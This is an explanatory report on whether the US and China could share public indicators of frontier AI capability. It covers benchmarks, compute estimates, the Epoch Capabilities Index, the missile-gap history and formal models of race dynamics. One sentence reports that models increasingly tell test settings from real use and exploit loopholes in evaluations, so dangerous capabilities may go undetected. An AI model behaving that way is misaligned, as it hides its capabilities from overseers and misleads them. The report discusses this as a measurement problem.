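# Shared public indicators of national frontier AI capability

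## What a shared indicator of national AI capability would be

A shared indicator of national AI capability is a published figure, or small set of figures, that describes what a country's artificial intelligence can do and that rival governments both accept as fair. The United States and China have not agreed on one. Officials, companies and journalists in both countries rely instead on private rankings, government tests and each other's statements, which lead to different conclusions.

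The idea matters because beliefs about a rival shape policy. A government that thinks its rival may reach an AI capability first has a reason to develop AI faster or with less care, an incentive known as race pressure. A government can also hold a false belief about a rival's capability or intentions, called a misperception. In the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, for example, many Americans wrongly thought the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. Common figures might correct misperceptions, but they might also give both sides a measure to compete on.

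### Basic terms

The technology in question is general-purpose AI, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. One example is Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, which heads the latest ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to the Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, a commentary on why American models have pulled ahead again.

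A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known weaknesses in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The score reflects how far the model gets towards turning each weakness into a working attack.

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run, test and alter it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and posted its weights later that month.

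Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates it in two ways for Llama 2-70B, a 2023 model from Meta. The first multiplies the 1,720,320 hours of chip time that Meta reported by the chip's peak speed and an assumed 40% utilisation, which gives about 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The second multiplies six operations by 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion units of training text, which gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The two estimates are within 10% of each other, but this comparison was possible only because Meta disclosed so much. Epoch AI has a compute figure for 38% of the 3,731 models in its database.

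A capability indicator is any published figure that people use to judge what a country's AI can do. Some indicators measure capability directly, through test scores. Epoch AI's, for example, shows that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. Other indicators measure inputs such as chips, spending or training compute, which can differ widely between models with similar scores. In Epoch AI's data, Grok 3, from the American company xAI, and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, came out a month apart in early 2025 with almost the same score. The training compute estimates are 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3 and 4 × 10²⁴ for R1, a ratio of nearly 90. By the scale in Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models*, the first estimate could be off by a factor of ten and the second by a factor of three. Even if both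 errors narrowed the gap, Grok 3 would still have used almost three times as much compute as R1.

### Trackers, statistics, exchanges and verification

Proposals for public figures on AI tend to run together four different things.

An independent tracker is a private body that collects or estimates figures on its own authority, without any government vouching for them. Examples include Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI, whose index combines many benchmark results into a single score per model.

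An official statistic is one that a government or intergovernmental body publishes using a stated method and is accountable for. The nearest equivalents for model capability are test reports from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which cover selected models rather than whole countries.

A data exchange is an agreed, regular handover of figures between governments. Washington and Beijing have no such public arrangement for AI. Their presidents' summit in September 2026 ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, 2026). The two governments did agree on a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026), but the channel is for reporting accidents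 and does not oblige anyone to report how capable their models are.

Verification means checking declared figures against independent evidence, such as inspections or satellite images. No agreed inspectorate does this for AI, though government testers sometimes check companies' claims. For example, Moonshot, a Chinese company, presented Kimi K3 as comparable to the best American models. In July 2026 British and American government institutes tested the model's skill at cyberattacks, and UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that it performed "significantly below" the leading models. The tests were not part of any agreement with China and included no right of reply.

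Even an accurate tracker may not influence the Chinese or US government. Both governments might join a data exchange and still submit false figures unless the figures are verified in some way.

### The chain from measurement to decision

A shared indicator is useful only if five steps succeed, and each can fail. Someone has to measure something, attribute the result to a country and publish it. Both sides then have to believe the result, and that belief has to change a decision.

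Capability measurements are less certain than a ranking suggests. UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it. K3's overall cyber score therefore rests on ExploitBench alone, while the other models' scores draw on many more tasks in several areas, so the testers gave K3 a wider margin of error. The main finding still looks sound because a second test gave a consistent result. In a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached 28.5.

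The choice of tests can change a country's rank even when its models stay the same. In late October 2026 Artificial Analysis revised its index, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more unpublished problems. The Kimi model that had ranked fourth in the world fell much lower, and the best Chinese entry, Kimi K3.1 Pro, now ranks twelfth. 祁 thinks the revision is reasonable because long, independent work matters more than answering questions, and suspects that the older benchmarks hid part of the gap. That may well be right, but a government that watched only the rank would have mistaken the revision for a sudden decline in Chinese capability.

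Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. A low score may therefore understate what a model can do.

A model's score also does not measure how widely a country uses AI or what its armed forces do with it. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share probably remains below 10%, according to the same source. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) treats models, economic diffusion and military use as separate dimensions of the US–China contest. It argues that Washington concentrates on frontier models, while Beijing increasingly concentrates on rapidly deploying cheaper, good-enough models at scale. If that is correct, an indicator built only on frontier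 scores measures only the dimension on which the United States concentrates. Benchmarks are an even weaker guide to military use. The simulated network in the K3 test, for example, had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas a real target would have both.

### Whose capability is it?

Companies build the models, so a national indicator needs a rule for assigning each score to a country. Epoch AI uses the country of the developing organisation and allows more than one. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025) uses the location of the primary organisation with which a system's authors are affiliated. CAISI refers to models from a "PRC-based developer" (PRC stands for the People's Republic of China). These rules usually assign a model to the same country.

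Google DeepMind is hard to assign to one country. The company has its head office in London but belongs to Alphabet, an American group, and Epoch AI lists its models under both the United Kingdom and the United States. Its Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on Epoch AI's index in late 2025, two points above OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while no Chinese model had passed 147. The UK was therefore ahead of China only if Gemini counts as British. Epoch AI's statement that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States holds only if Gemini is at least partly American.

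For a comparison of the United States with China alone, the double listing changes little, because nobody counts Gemini as Chinese. Kimi K3 is harder to classify. Its developer, Moonshot, is Chinese, but *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Chris McGuire, Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) reports that the White House has stated that Moonshot trained the model on banned American chips in Thailand and on data taken illicitly from American laboratories. The alleged method is distillation, which here means querying a rival's model up to millions of times and training one's own on the answers. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers also now build products on Chinese open models.

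One response is to split the score. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which rests on domestic chips, talent and data, and a US-derived part, which rests on sources such as smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. This division matters a great deal for estimating what China could build if American chips and models were out of reach, but it is irrelevant to judging what attacks a model could support today. Benchmarks also can't measure the two parts separately, and Beijing is unlikely to accept an indicator that labels part of its achievement as stolen.

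Open weights further weaken the link between a model's capabilities and the country where it was developed. Once Moonshot released K3's weights, anyone in any country who could rent enough advanced chips could run the model.

### Publication, belief and decision

Much of the information an indicator would need is not public. JPMorganChase notes that neither the two governments nor their companies have an incentive to disclose progress or constraints, so the true state of the competition becomes visible only when an event reveals it. For example, the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 showed a far narrower gap than many had expected. Disclosure is also uneven across companies. Epoch AI has confident compute estimates for several DeepSeek models but lists the compute for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 as unknown.

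Publishing a figure does not ensure that people will believe it. In early October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference between the two countries' top models at around 3%, the lowest on record. The same week, Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, put the American lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Two months later, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models, while Artificial Analysis gave it 47 points against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. All four figures could have been reported honestly, since they come from different tests and use different units, but readers in Washington or Beijing can pick whichever suits them.

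Even a figure that everyone believes may not change decisions, or may push them in opposite directions. Sullivan cited the six-month lead but warned that staying ahead should not come at the expense of safety. McGuire, who puts the gap at a similar six to eight months, concludes that Washington should cut Chinese developers off from American computing power. For tilmanr and Schaeffer, the present gap is the wrong quantity. A government deciding whether its companies can slow down needs to know how large the gap would be if they did, and tests of existing models cannot settle that.

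### Five tests for a candidate indicator

An indicator that is to survive the whole chain has to meet five conditions.

1. It must be comparable across countries, measuring the same thing in the same way on both sides. A score from one benchmark set against scores from many, as with Kimi K3, meets this only in part.
2. It must be checkable by someone who does not trust the publisher. Outsiders can rerun a test on an open-weight model, whereas they can often only guess at the training compute of a closed one.
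3. It must be hard to game. ExploitBench is public, so a developer could train a model on its tasks. A held-out test, whose tasks stay secret, removes that temptation.
4. It must be safe to disclose. Information that proves what a country can do may also help a rival to compete or attack, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off.
5. It must be acceptable to both sides, in its method and in who runs it as well as in its result.

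These conditions conflict. Keeping a test secret makes it harder to game but also harder for outsiders to check. Somebody also has to hold the secret, and Beijing would be unlikely to trust CAISI with it, or Washington a Chinese institute. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials recommend AI safety talks with China partly because the talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That gives Beijing a reason to be cautious about disclosure.

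An indicator would be easier to check for China than for the United States. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can test the best published ones in full. The leading American models are closed, and testers have only the access that a few companies choose to grant.

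## When knowing a rival's position slows a race and when it speeds it up

Even an indicator that met all five conditions, and that Washington and Beijing both believed, might not calm the competition between them. Most scholars of war and arms races treat ignorance about a rival as a danger, but in some mathematical models of technology races, knowledge can be worse. The effect depends largely on how close the rivals are and how much a small lead is worth.

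### The case for better information

Robert Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) gives a classic account of the problem, based on the security dilemma. A government that arms to protect itself makes its neighbours less safe, so they arm too. Each government knows that its own weapons are defensive and assumes that its rival knows this as well, so it takes the rival's build-up as a sign of hostility rather than fear. Overestimating the rival's strength speeds up this spiral, because the government builds weapons to counter ones that don't exist, which gives the rival a reason to build more.

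James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) shows how private information can lead even rational governments to war. War is costly, so there is usually some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. They can miss it because each knows its own strength better than the other does and has reasons to misrepresent it. A weak state may gain by bluffing, and a strong one by hiding what it has. The main theoretical argument for a shared indicator is therefore that evidence neither side controls is much more credible than what governments say about themselves.

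*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reviews formal models of conventional arms races, in which states stockpile weapons of a known type. In most of these models, better information about a rival's capabilities tends to reduce risk. One model finds that states still prefer secrecy because it gets them better bargains, even when it makes war more likely, which helps explain why governments rarely volunteer the information.

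The history of the first atomic bomb suggests that knowing a rival is behind might discourage people from starting a race but may not slow one already under way. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing to support the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Fear of Germany had started the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. But the project did not slow down, and it kept taking unnecessary risks, even after Germany was clearly going to lose the war.

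### The missile gap

The best-documented case of a false belief about a rival's technology is the missile gap. On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and less than six weeks later it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready for use between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970).

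The estimators detected nearly every successful test flight and could work out the missile's range and likely warhead, but they had very little evidence about how many missiles the Soviet Union was building. In February 1961 Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that wrote the estimates, drafted a note admitting that his staff would rather have given no numbers, but felt the threat was too important to leave them out.

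Agencies estimated the size of the Soviet force from assumptions about Soviet aims instead of evidence. An internal CIA history by Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, describes the disagreement. Some agencies thought Moscow wanted military superiority. Others thought it wanted a strong deterrent, or only a modest force because it cared more about space. Each view led to a different estimate. The Air Force thought Moscow wanted superiority and forecast the largest Soviet force, which was also the forecast that best supported its own budget.

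Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the error by announcing in February 1959 that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs. He was bluffing, as Fearon's argument would lead us to expect of the weaker side.

American politics made the error harder to correct. When the estimators began to lower their figures, Senator Lyndon Johnson opened a hearing in January 1960 by asking why they had changed the yardstick. The defence secretary, Thomas Gates, had just explained that the new figures reflected what Moscow intended to build rather than what it could build. The change was sensible, but to sceptical senators it looked like a way to make the threat disappear. Any index that revises its method, as Artificial Analysis did in October 2026, risks the same suspicion.

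Better evidence came in August 1960, when the first fully successful Corona satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights had. Analysts still needed many more, because they had to show that there was no large missile force anywhere in a vast country. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel who was passing secrets to the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. By September the agencies had cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers in the *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961), which the State Department later published.

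| Date | Joint estimate, February 1960 | Air Force estimate, February 1960 | Joint estimate, September 1961 | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | – | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 10–25 (September) | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | – | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 75–125 | 91 |

The correction made American forecasts much more accurate. The old forecast for mid-1963 was about four times too high, while the new range contained the true number. Bird and Bird add that the correction gave Washington a sounder basis for buying weapons in 1962 and 1963 and exposed Khrushchev's bluff just as the Berlin crisis was reaching its peak.

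It did much less to change beliefs about what Moscow wanted. The September estimate still held that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable. The analysts explained the tiny force they had found by supposing that Moscow was waiting for a better missile. The Air Force rejected even the new count, putting the Soviet force at about 50 launchers and expecting about 250 by mid-1963.

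The correction did not stop the build-up either. By Emery-Xu and colleagues' figures, the United States had about 40 ICBMs in 1961 and more than 1,000 by 1965, so it built nearly all of them after learning that it was ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly sharing its capabilities. The timing of the build-up is evidence against this argument but doesn't refute it. After 1957 the United States had started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, and programmes of that size are hard to cancel. Accurate figures came too late to stop the build-up in 1961, but they might have done so in 1958.

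The Soviet Union also built quickly. A later American estimate, published by the State Department, put its force at 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964. By 1967 it had more than 700, according to *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity* (2016), the script of a 1968 news broadcast. Much of this growth would probably have come even without the public exposure of Moscow's weakness. American analysts believed that Moscow had been working on its second generation of missiles since about 1958, well before the exposure.

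### A model in which knowledge adds danger

The missile gap was about how many weapons each side had of a type both could already build, whereas race pressure in AI is partly about who reaches a new capability first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of such a race.

Each team in the model has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.6, it has a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of causing a disaster that harms everyone.

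A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity, *e*. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

The model covers three cases. With no information, teams do not know anyone's capability, including their own. With private information, each team knows only its own. With public information, every team knows every team's capability. For each case, the paper works out the equilibrium, meaning the safety levels at which no team would gain by changing only its own.

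Suppose two bitter rivals, with *e* = 1, can each have a capability from 0 to 2. The leader has a capability of 1.2. The laggard has 1.1 in a close race and 0.1 in a lopsided one.

With no information, both teams choose complete safety in either race. If a team lowers its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by half a point, but it also adds a point of disaster risk in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. These effects cancel out, so the team gains nothing by lowering its safety.

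With private information, a team sets its safety level at its capability divided by 1 + *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams can be careful because they expect to win. The leader here has a capability of 1.2, so it chooses a safety level of 0.6. It does so in both races because it can't tell which one it is in.

With public information, the leader can base its safety level on the gap. Suppose it chose a level of 0.6 in the close race. The laggard could overtake it by choosing a level just below 0.5, and would then have almost a 50% chance of success instead of letting its enemy win. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level until overtaking is no longer worthwhile for the laggard. This happens when the leader's level equals the gap divided by the enmity, which gives 0.1 here. In the lopsided race the gap is 1.1, too large for the laggard to close at any safety level, so the leader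 can be completely safe.

| Chance of disaster | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close race (1.2 against 1.1) | 0% | 40% | 90% |
| Lopsided race (1.2 against 0.1) | 0% | 40% | 0% |

Public information thus makes the lopsided race safe and the close race far more dangerous. Whether it helps on average depends on how often rivals turn out to be close. The paper's formulas give the average over every possible pair of capabilities:

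| Teams | Maximum capability (µ) | Enmity (*e*) | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When capability varies widely (µ = 10), public information is about seven times as dangerous as private information. Under private information only weak teams take risks, so the winner is reckless only when both teams are weak, which becomes rare as the range of capability widens. Public information also leads two strong teams to take risks when their capabilities are close.

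The paper's formulas do not always support its abstract's conclusion that more knowledge means more danger. In the third row, public information is safer than private information. Capability varies little in that case, so a team that knows only its own position nearly always cuts corners on safety, while a team that can see it has a comfortable lead does not need to.

Other features of the race matter at least as much as information. Halving enmity in the first row cuts the risk under public information from 42% to 23%, a larger drop than secrecy would bring. Going from two teams to five raises every risk figure and almost removes the differences between them. This is a problem for a national indicator, because several companies in each country compete with one another as well as with companies abroad.

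The percentages illustrate the model's logic and are not forecasts. The no-information column has little practical use, because governments and companies usually have some idea of their own strength. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI research was close to the no-information case, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. Companies can now compare their own models with their rivals' on dozens of benchmarks, so the realistic choice is between private and public information.

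### Luck and desperate laggards

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, and Emery-Xu and colleagues add it to the model. They call a state's capability minus its safety level its performance, *k*. State 1 then wins with this probability:

exp(*m* × *k*₁) / [exp(*m* × *k*₁) + exp(*m* × *k*₂)]

The new quantity, *m*, is decisiveness, or how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. If one state leads by 0.1, it wins 52% of the time at a decisiveness of 1, 65% at 6, and 99% at 50. The last case is close to Armstrong and colleagues' original assumption.

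In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main simulation, with high enmity (0.9), public information is riskier than private when decisiveness is above about 6 and safer when it is below. When decisiveness is low, luck matters a great deal, so cutting corners adds little to the chance of winning and even close rivals stay fairly careful. Public information still helps, because laggards can see that they are far behind and stop taking risks.

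The authors illustrate the model with four historical cases:

- The Soviet Union launched Sputnik for all to see when the two countries were close, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite four months later.
- South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme, and no rival raced to match it.
- Moscow concealed the true size of its missile force, and the United States, believing itself far behind, built as fast as it could.
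- Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries know that they are far behind the nuclear powers and do not try to catch up.

The cases fit the theory, but they were chosen to illustrate it, and each has other explanations. For instance, South Africa had no nuclear-armed neighbour to provoke, and members of the treaty also receive civilian nuclear technology in return for not building nuclear weapons.

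Decisiveness is therefore the most important number for AI, and nobody has measured it. The authors expect it to be low early in a field's development and high when the last steps are clear. In 2023 they warned against hype about rapid progress and cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away, which would put AI nearer the early stage. Progress since then makes that harder to assume, and the closer AI is to the final stage, the stronger the case in the model for keeping capabilities private.

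Governments' beliefs about decisiveness matter as much as its actual level. The Trump administration called its AI action plan "Winning the AI Race", and Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* criticises Washington for treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor. A government that sees AI this way will react to news of a close rival as if decisiveness were high. Emery-Xu and colleagues also suggest that a state might cut corners because it thinks its rival sees AI this way, even if the state itself does not. A table of test scores would not show whether a government holds either belief.

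Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, question a different assumption, that close races are the dangerous ones. In their working paper, states learn more about a technology over time. They can use that knowledge to deploy either the most powerful version they know how to build or a less powerful one they understand better. Each deployment may win the race, fail harmlessly or cause a disaster.

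In one example, a laggard that deploys its best technology runs an 11% risk of disaster with each attempt. After catching up with the leader, it could deploy something just as capable with a risk of only 1%, so catching up makes it less reckless. According to the summary of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, whether catching up reduces the danger depends on how hostile the rivals are and how capable the laggard is. If they are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard waits, and the danger comes when it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is not far behind, it takes the risk, and the race is more dangerous than it would be if the two were level.

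Each side in the model can always see where the other stands, so the model does not compare secrecy with openness. It suggests that an indicator could encourage risk-taking even when it does not show a tie. Most current estimates put China several months behind the United States, and a country in that position may think it can win only by taking risks. But the model has only three levels of knowledge, so it cannot be used to determine whether a lag of several months counts as a gap or a tie.

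In all three models, greater enmity never makes a race safer and often makes it more dangerous. Shared figures might reduce enmity if agreeing on them built some trust, but none of the models includes that effect.

### What the public believes

Voters' beliefs about a rival can matter as much as officials' beliefs. The missile gap became a theme of John F. Kennedy's 1960 presidential campaign while the government's estimates of Soviet missiles were already falling. Many Americans now think their country is behind in AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that in a June 2026 survey of 3,488 American adults, 36% said China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% said the United States was, 18% called the two equal and 33% were not sure.

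Most test-based indicators put the United States ahead. Some respondents may be wrong, but the question did not define "more advanced", and some may have been thinking of robots or of how widely China uses AI. Chatbot users were somewhat more likely than others to put the United States ahead (16% against 9%), but equally likely to put China ahead (36%). Democrats and Democratic leaners chose China more often than Republicans and Republican leaners did (43% against 30%).

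The belief is not new. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a survey in which Americans rated the AI research of either their own country or China against that of other industrialised countries. Ten per cent called American research the best in the world and 7% said this of Chinese research, but 52% rated Chinese research above average or better, compared with 46% for American research. Each person rated only one country, so these figures are not directly comparable with Pew's, but neither survey found that the public was confident of an American lead.

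Someone who learned that the United States was ahead might worry less, or might become more eager to protect the lead. In the Pew survey, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in AI, and another 34% said it was somewhat important.

An experiment in GovAI's report comes close to addressing this question. Researchers showed some respondents one of three short news articles. One quoted a security official on the need to stay ahead of China, another quoted Elon Musk on the risk that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, and the third quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. Only the Musk article had a clear effect, a 27% drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI.

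However, the articles contained arguments but no accurate figures on who was ahead. GovAI's researchers left testing the effect of such figures to future work, noting that exaggerated accounts of Chinese AI could worsen tensions. Their other results suggest that a correction might not change opinion much. Support for investing in military AI was almost uncorrelated with support for cooperating with China (−0.05), meaning that many respondents saw no conflict between the two. The survey also covered only Americans, and a shared indicator would have to influence Chinese opinion as well.

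### Intentions and agreements

Accurate capability figures do little to solve the problem that Jervis described, because they don't show what a rival intends. In September 1961 American analysts could count Soviet launchers fairly well but still believed that Moscow wanted hundreds more. A Chinese official who accepted that American models were six months ahead would still not know whether Washington planned to use the lead for bargaining, for safety work or for military advantage. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that one side's reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other. This could happen even if both sides agreed on every score.

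The models leave out negotiation, so each player sees the figures and then acts alone. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that information plays a different role when agreements are possible, since each state can make its own restraint depend on what the other does. A government might slow down if it could see that its rival had slowed down too. To see that, it would need regular figures on the rival's activity rather than a single ranking, which would also make the transparency-security trade-off harder.

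Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022) models one such bargain, in which the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. When the prize for leading is large, the size of the gap between them determines whether the bargain can hold. Two governments negotiating one would therefore have to agree first on the size of that gap.

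## Turning many benchmark results into one national comparison

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for each model, is one of the few published tools for measuring the gap between countries. It clearly shows which country is ahead, but the size of the lead in months is much less certain because it depends on which models one compares and how one converts index points into months.

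### One scale from many tests

Nobody runs every model on every benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks but has only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible results, about a fifth. Simply averaging each model's scores would be misleading, because older models were mostly tested on older, easier benchmarks and newer models are tested on harder ones.

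Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, can be used to compare models tested on different benchmarks. It estimates test-takers' ability and the difficulty of the questions together, so that examiners can compare students who sat different exams. Suppose models A and B were tested on one benchmark, and models B and C on a harder one. B's two results show how much harder the second benchmark is, which makes it possible to compare A with C.

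The index uses this formula:

expected score = 1 / [1 + exp(−*α* × (*C* − *D*))]

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the expected score rises around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

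| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The formula also works in reverse, converting a benchmark score into an ECI. A model that scored 39% on WeirdML would have an ECI of about 140, and one that scored 72% on ARC-AGI would have an ECI of about 150. The two models are about ten points apart, even though they have no test in common.

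Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes in advance, so the fit has to estimate them together with the capabilities. Ho and colleagues started every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusted them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values.

Epoch AI has since replaced this with a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each quantity and allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. The index now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A model gets a score only if at least four of its results fall between 10% and 90%. The fit does not use release dates, developers or computing power, so it contains no assumption about who should be ahead.

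Benchmark results alone can't determine the scale, because adding ten to every capability and difficulty score would leave all the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore sets two models' scores by definition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Both models are American, but using two Chinese models instead would change the scores without changing the ranking. Every other model has a 90% credible interval, a range with a 90% chance of containing its true position relative to those two anchors.

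The index does reasonably well on the second of the five conditions for a shared indicator, that a distrustful outsider can check it. Epoch AI publishes the code, so a Chinese institute could rerun the fit or drop benchmarks it disliked. The institute might still not accept the index, because Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, paid for the original paper and employs two of its five authors, although Epoch AI owns the index and describes it as independent.

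### From points to months

A difference of seven points means little to a minister, so people usually convert it into time, for example by dividing it by the yearly rate of progress. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 152.0 and DeepSeek-V3.2 at 144.6, a difference of 7.4 points. Epoch AI later estimated that the best score in the world had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Dividing 7.4 by 14 gives about 0.53 years, or just over six months.

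The other way is to compare dates. The first American models to reach 144.6 were OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, both released on 16 April 2025. The first Chinese model to reach that level was Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which scored 145.3 on 25 July, 3.3 months later. DeepSeek-V3.2 reached it on 1 December, 7.5 months after o3. Either figure could be reported as "the gap", but 3.3 months is how long China took to reach the level, and 7.5 months is how long DeepSeek took.

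The uncertainty intervals around the scores widen the range of possible answers further. GPT-5.2's interval ran from 148.8 to 157.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 141.0 to 147.2. They don't overlap, so there is little doubt that GPT-5.2 was the better model, but its true lead could be anywhere from 1.6 to 16.2 points, or 1.4 to 14 months. The extremes are unlikely because both scores would have to be wrong by that much in opposite directions. If their errors were independent, the range would be roughly three to 12 months. That still includes both a close race and a comfortable lead, which call for very different behaviour in the models of Armstrong and colleagues.

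The points method also needs the right yearly rate. Before developers trained models to reason at length before answering, the best score rose by only 6 points a year. At that rate, the same 7.4 points would be worth 15 months. When progress speeds up, the same difference in points converts to fewer months. Because the rate describes the world's best models, nearly all of them American, the result shows how long ago the United States was at China's level. How long China will need to catch up depends on China's own pace.

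Dividing points by a rate faces a deeper objection. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no measure on which one unit always represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree does for temperature. A higher score is decent evidence that a model is better, but a small step in score could be a large step in capability, or the reverse. If Lewis is right, the points method relies on a distance that the index can't measure. Comparing dates is safer, since it only requires the index to put models in the right order. It is also easier for a sceptic to check, because it involves only two models and their release dates. Its weakness is that companies choose when to release their models.

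### Epoch AI's results for the United States and China

For its own estimate, Epoch AI uses a day-by-day version of the dates method. For each day, it takes the best Chinese score so far, finds the most recent leading American model that was no better, and counts the time that has passed. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. It leaves out the first model from each country, LLaMA-65B and Baichuan1-7B, because neither was likely at the true frontier.

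This calculation produces the seven-month average and the range of four to 14 months. The United States led throughout. The largest gap comes from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had one of the smallest gaps, arriving about four months after Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most recent leading American model it had matched.

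The gap drops when a strong Chinese model appears and then grows by a day each day until the next one, a pattern that an average hides. China's best score barely moved between July and December 2025, so by the same rule the gap had doubled to about eight months when DeepSeek-V3.2 came out. A government that checked in July would therefore have reached a quite different conclusion from one that checked in December.

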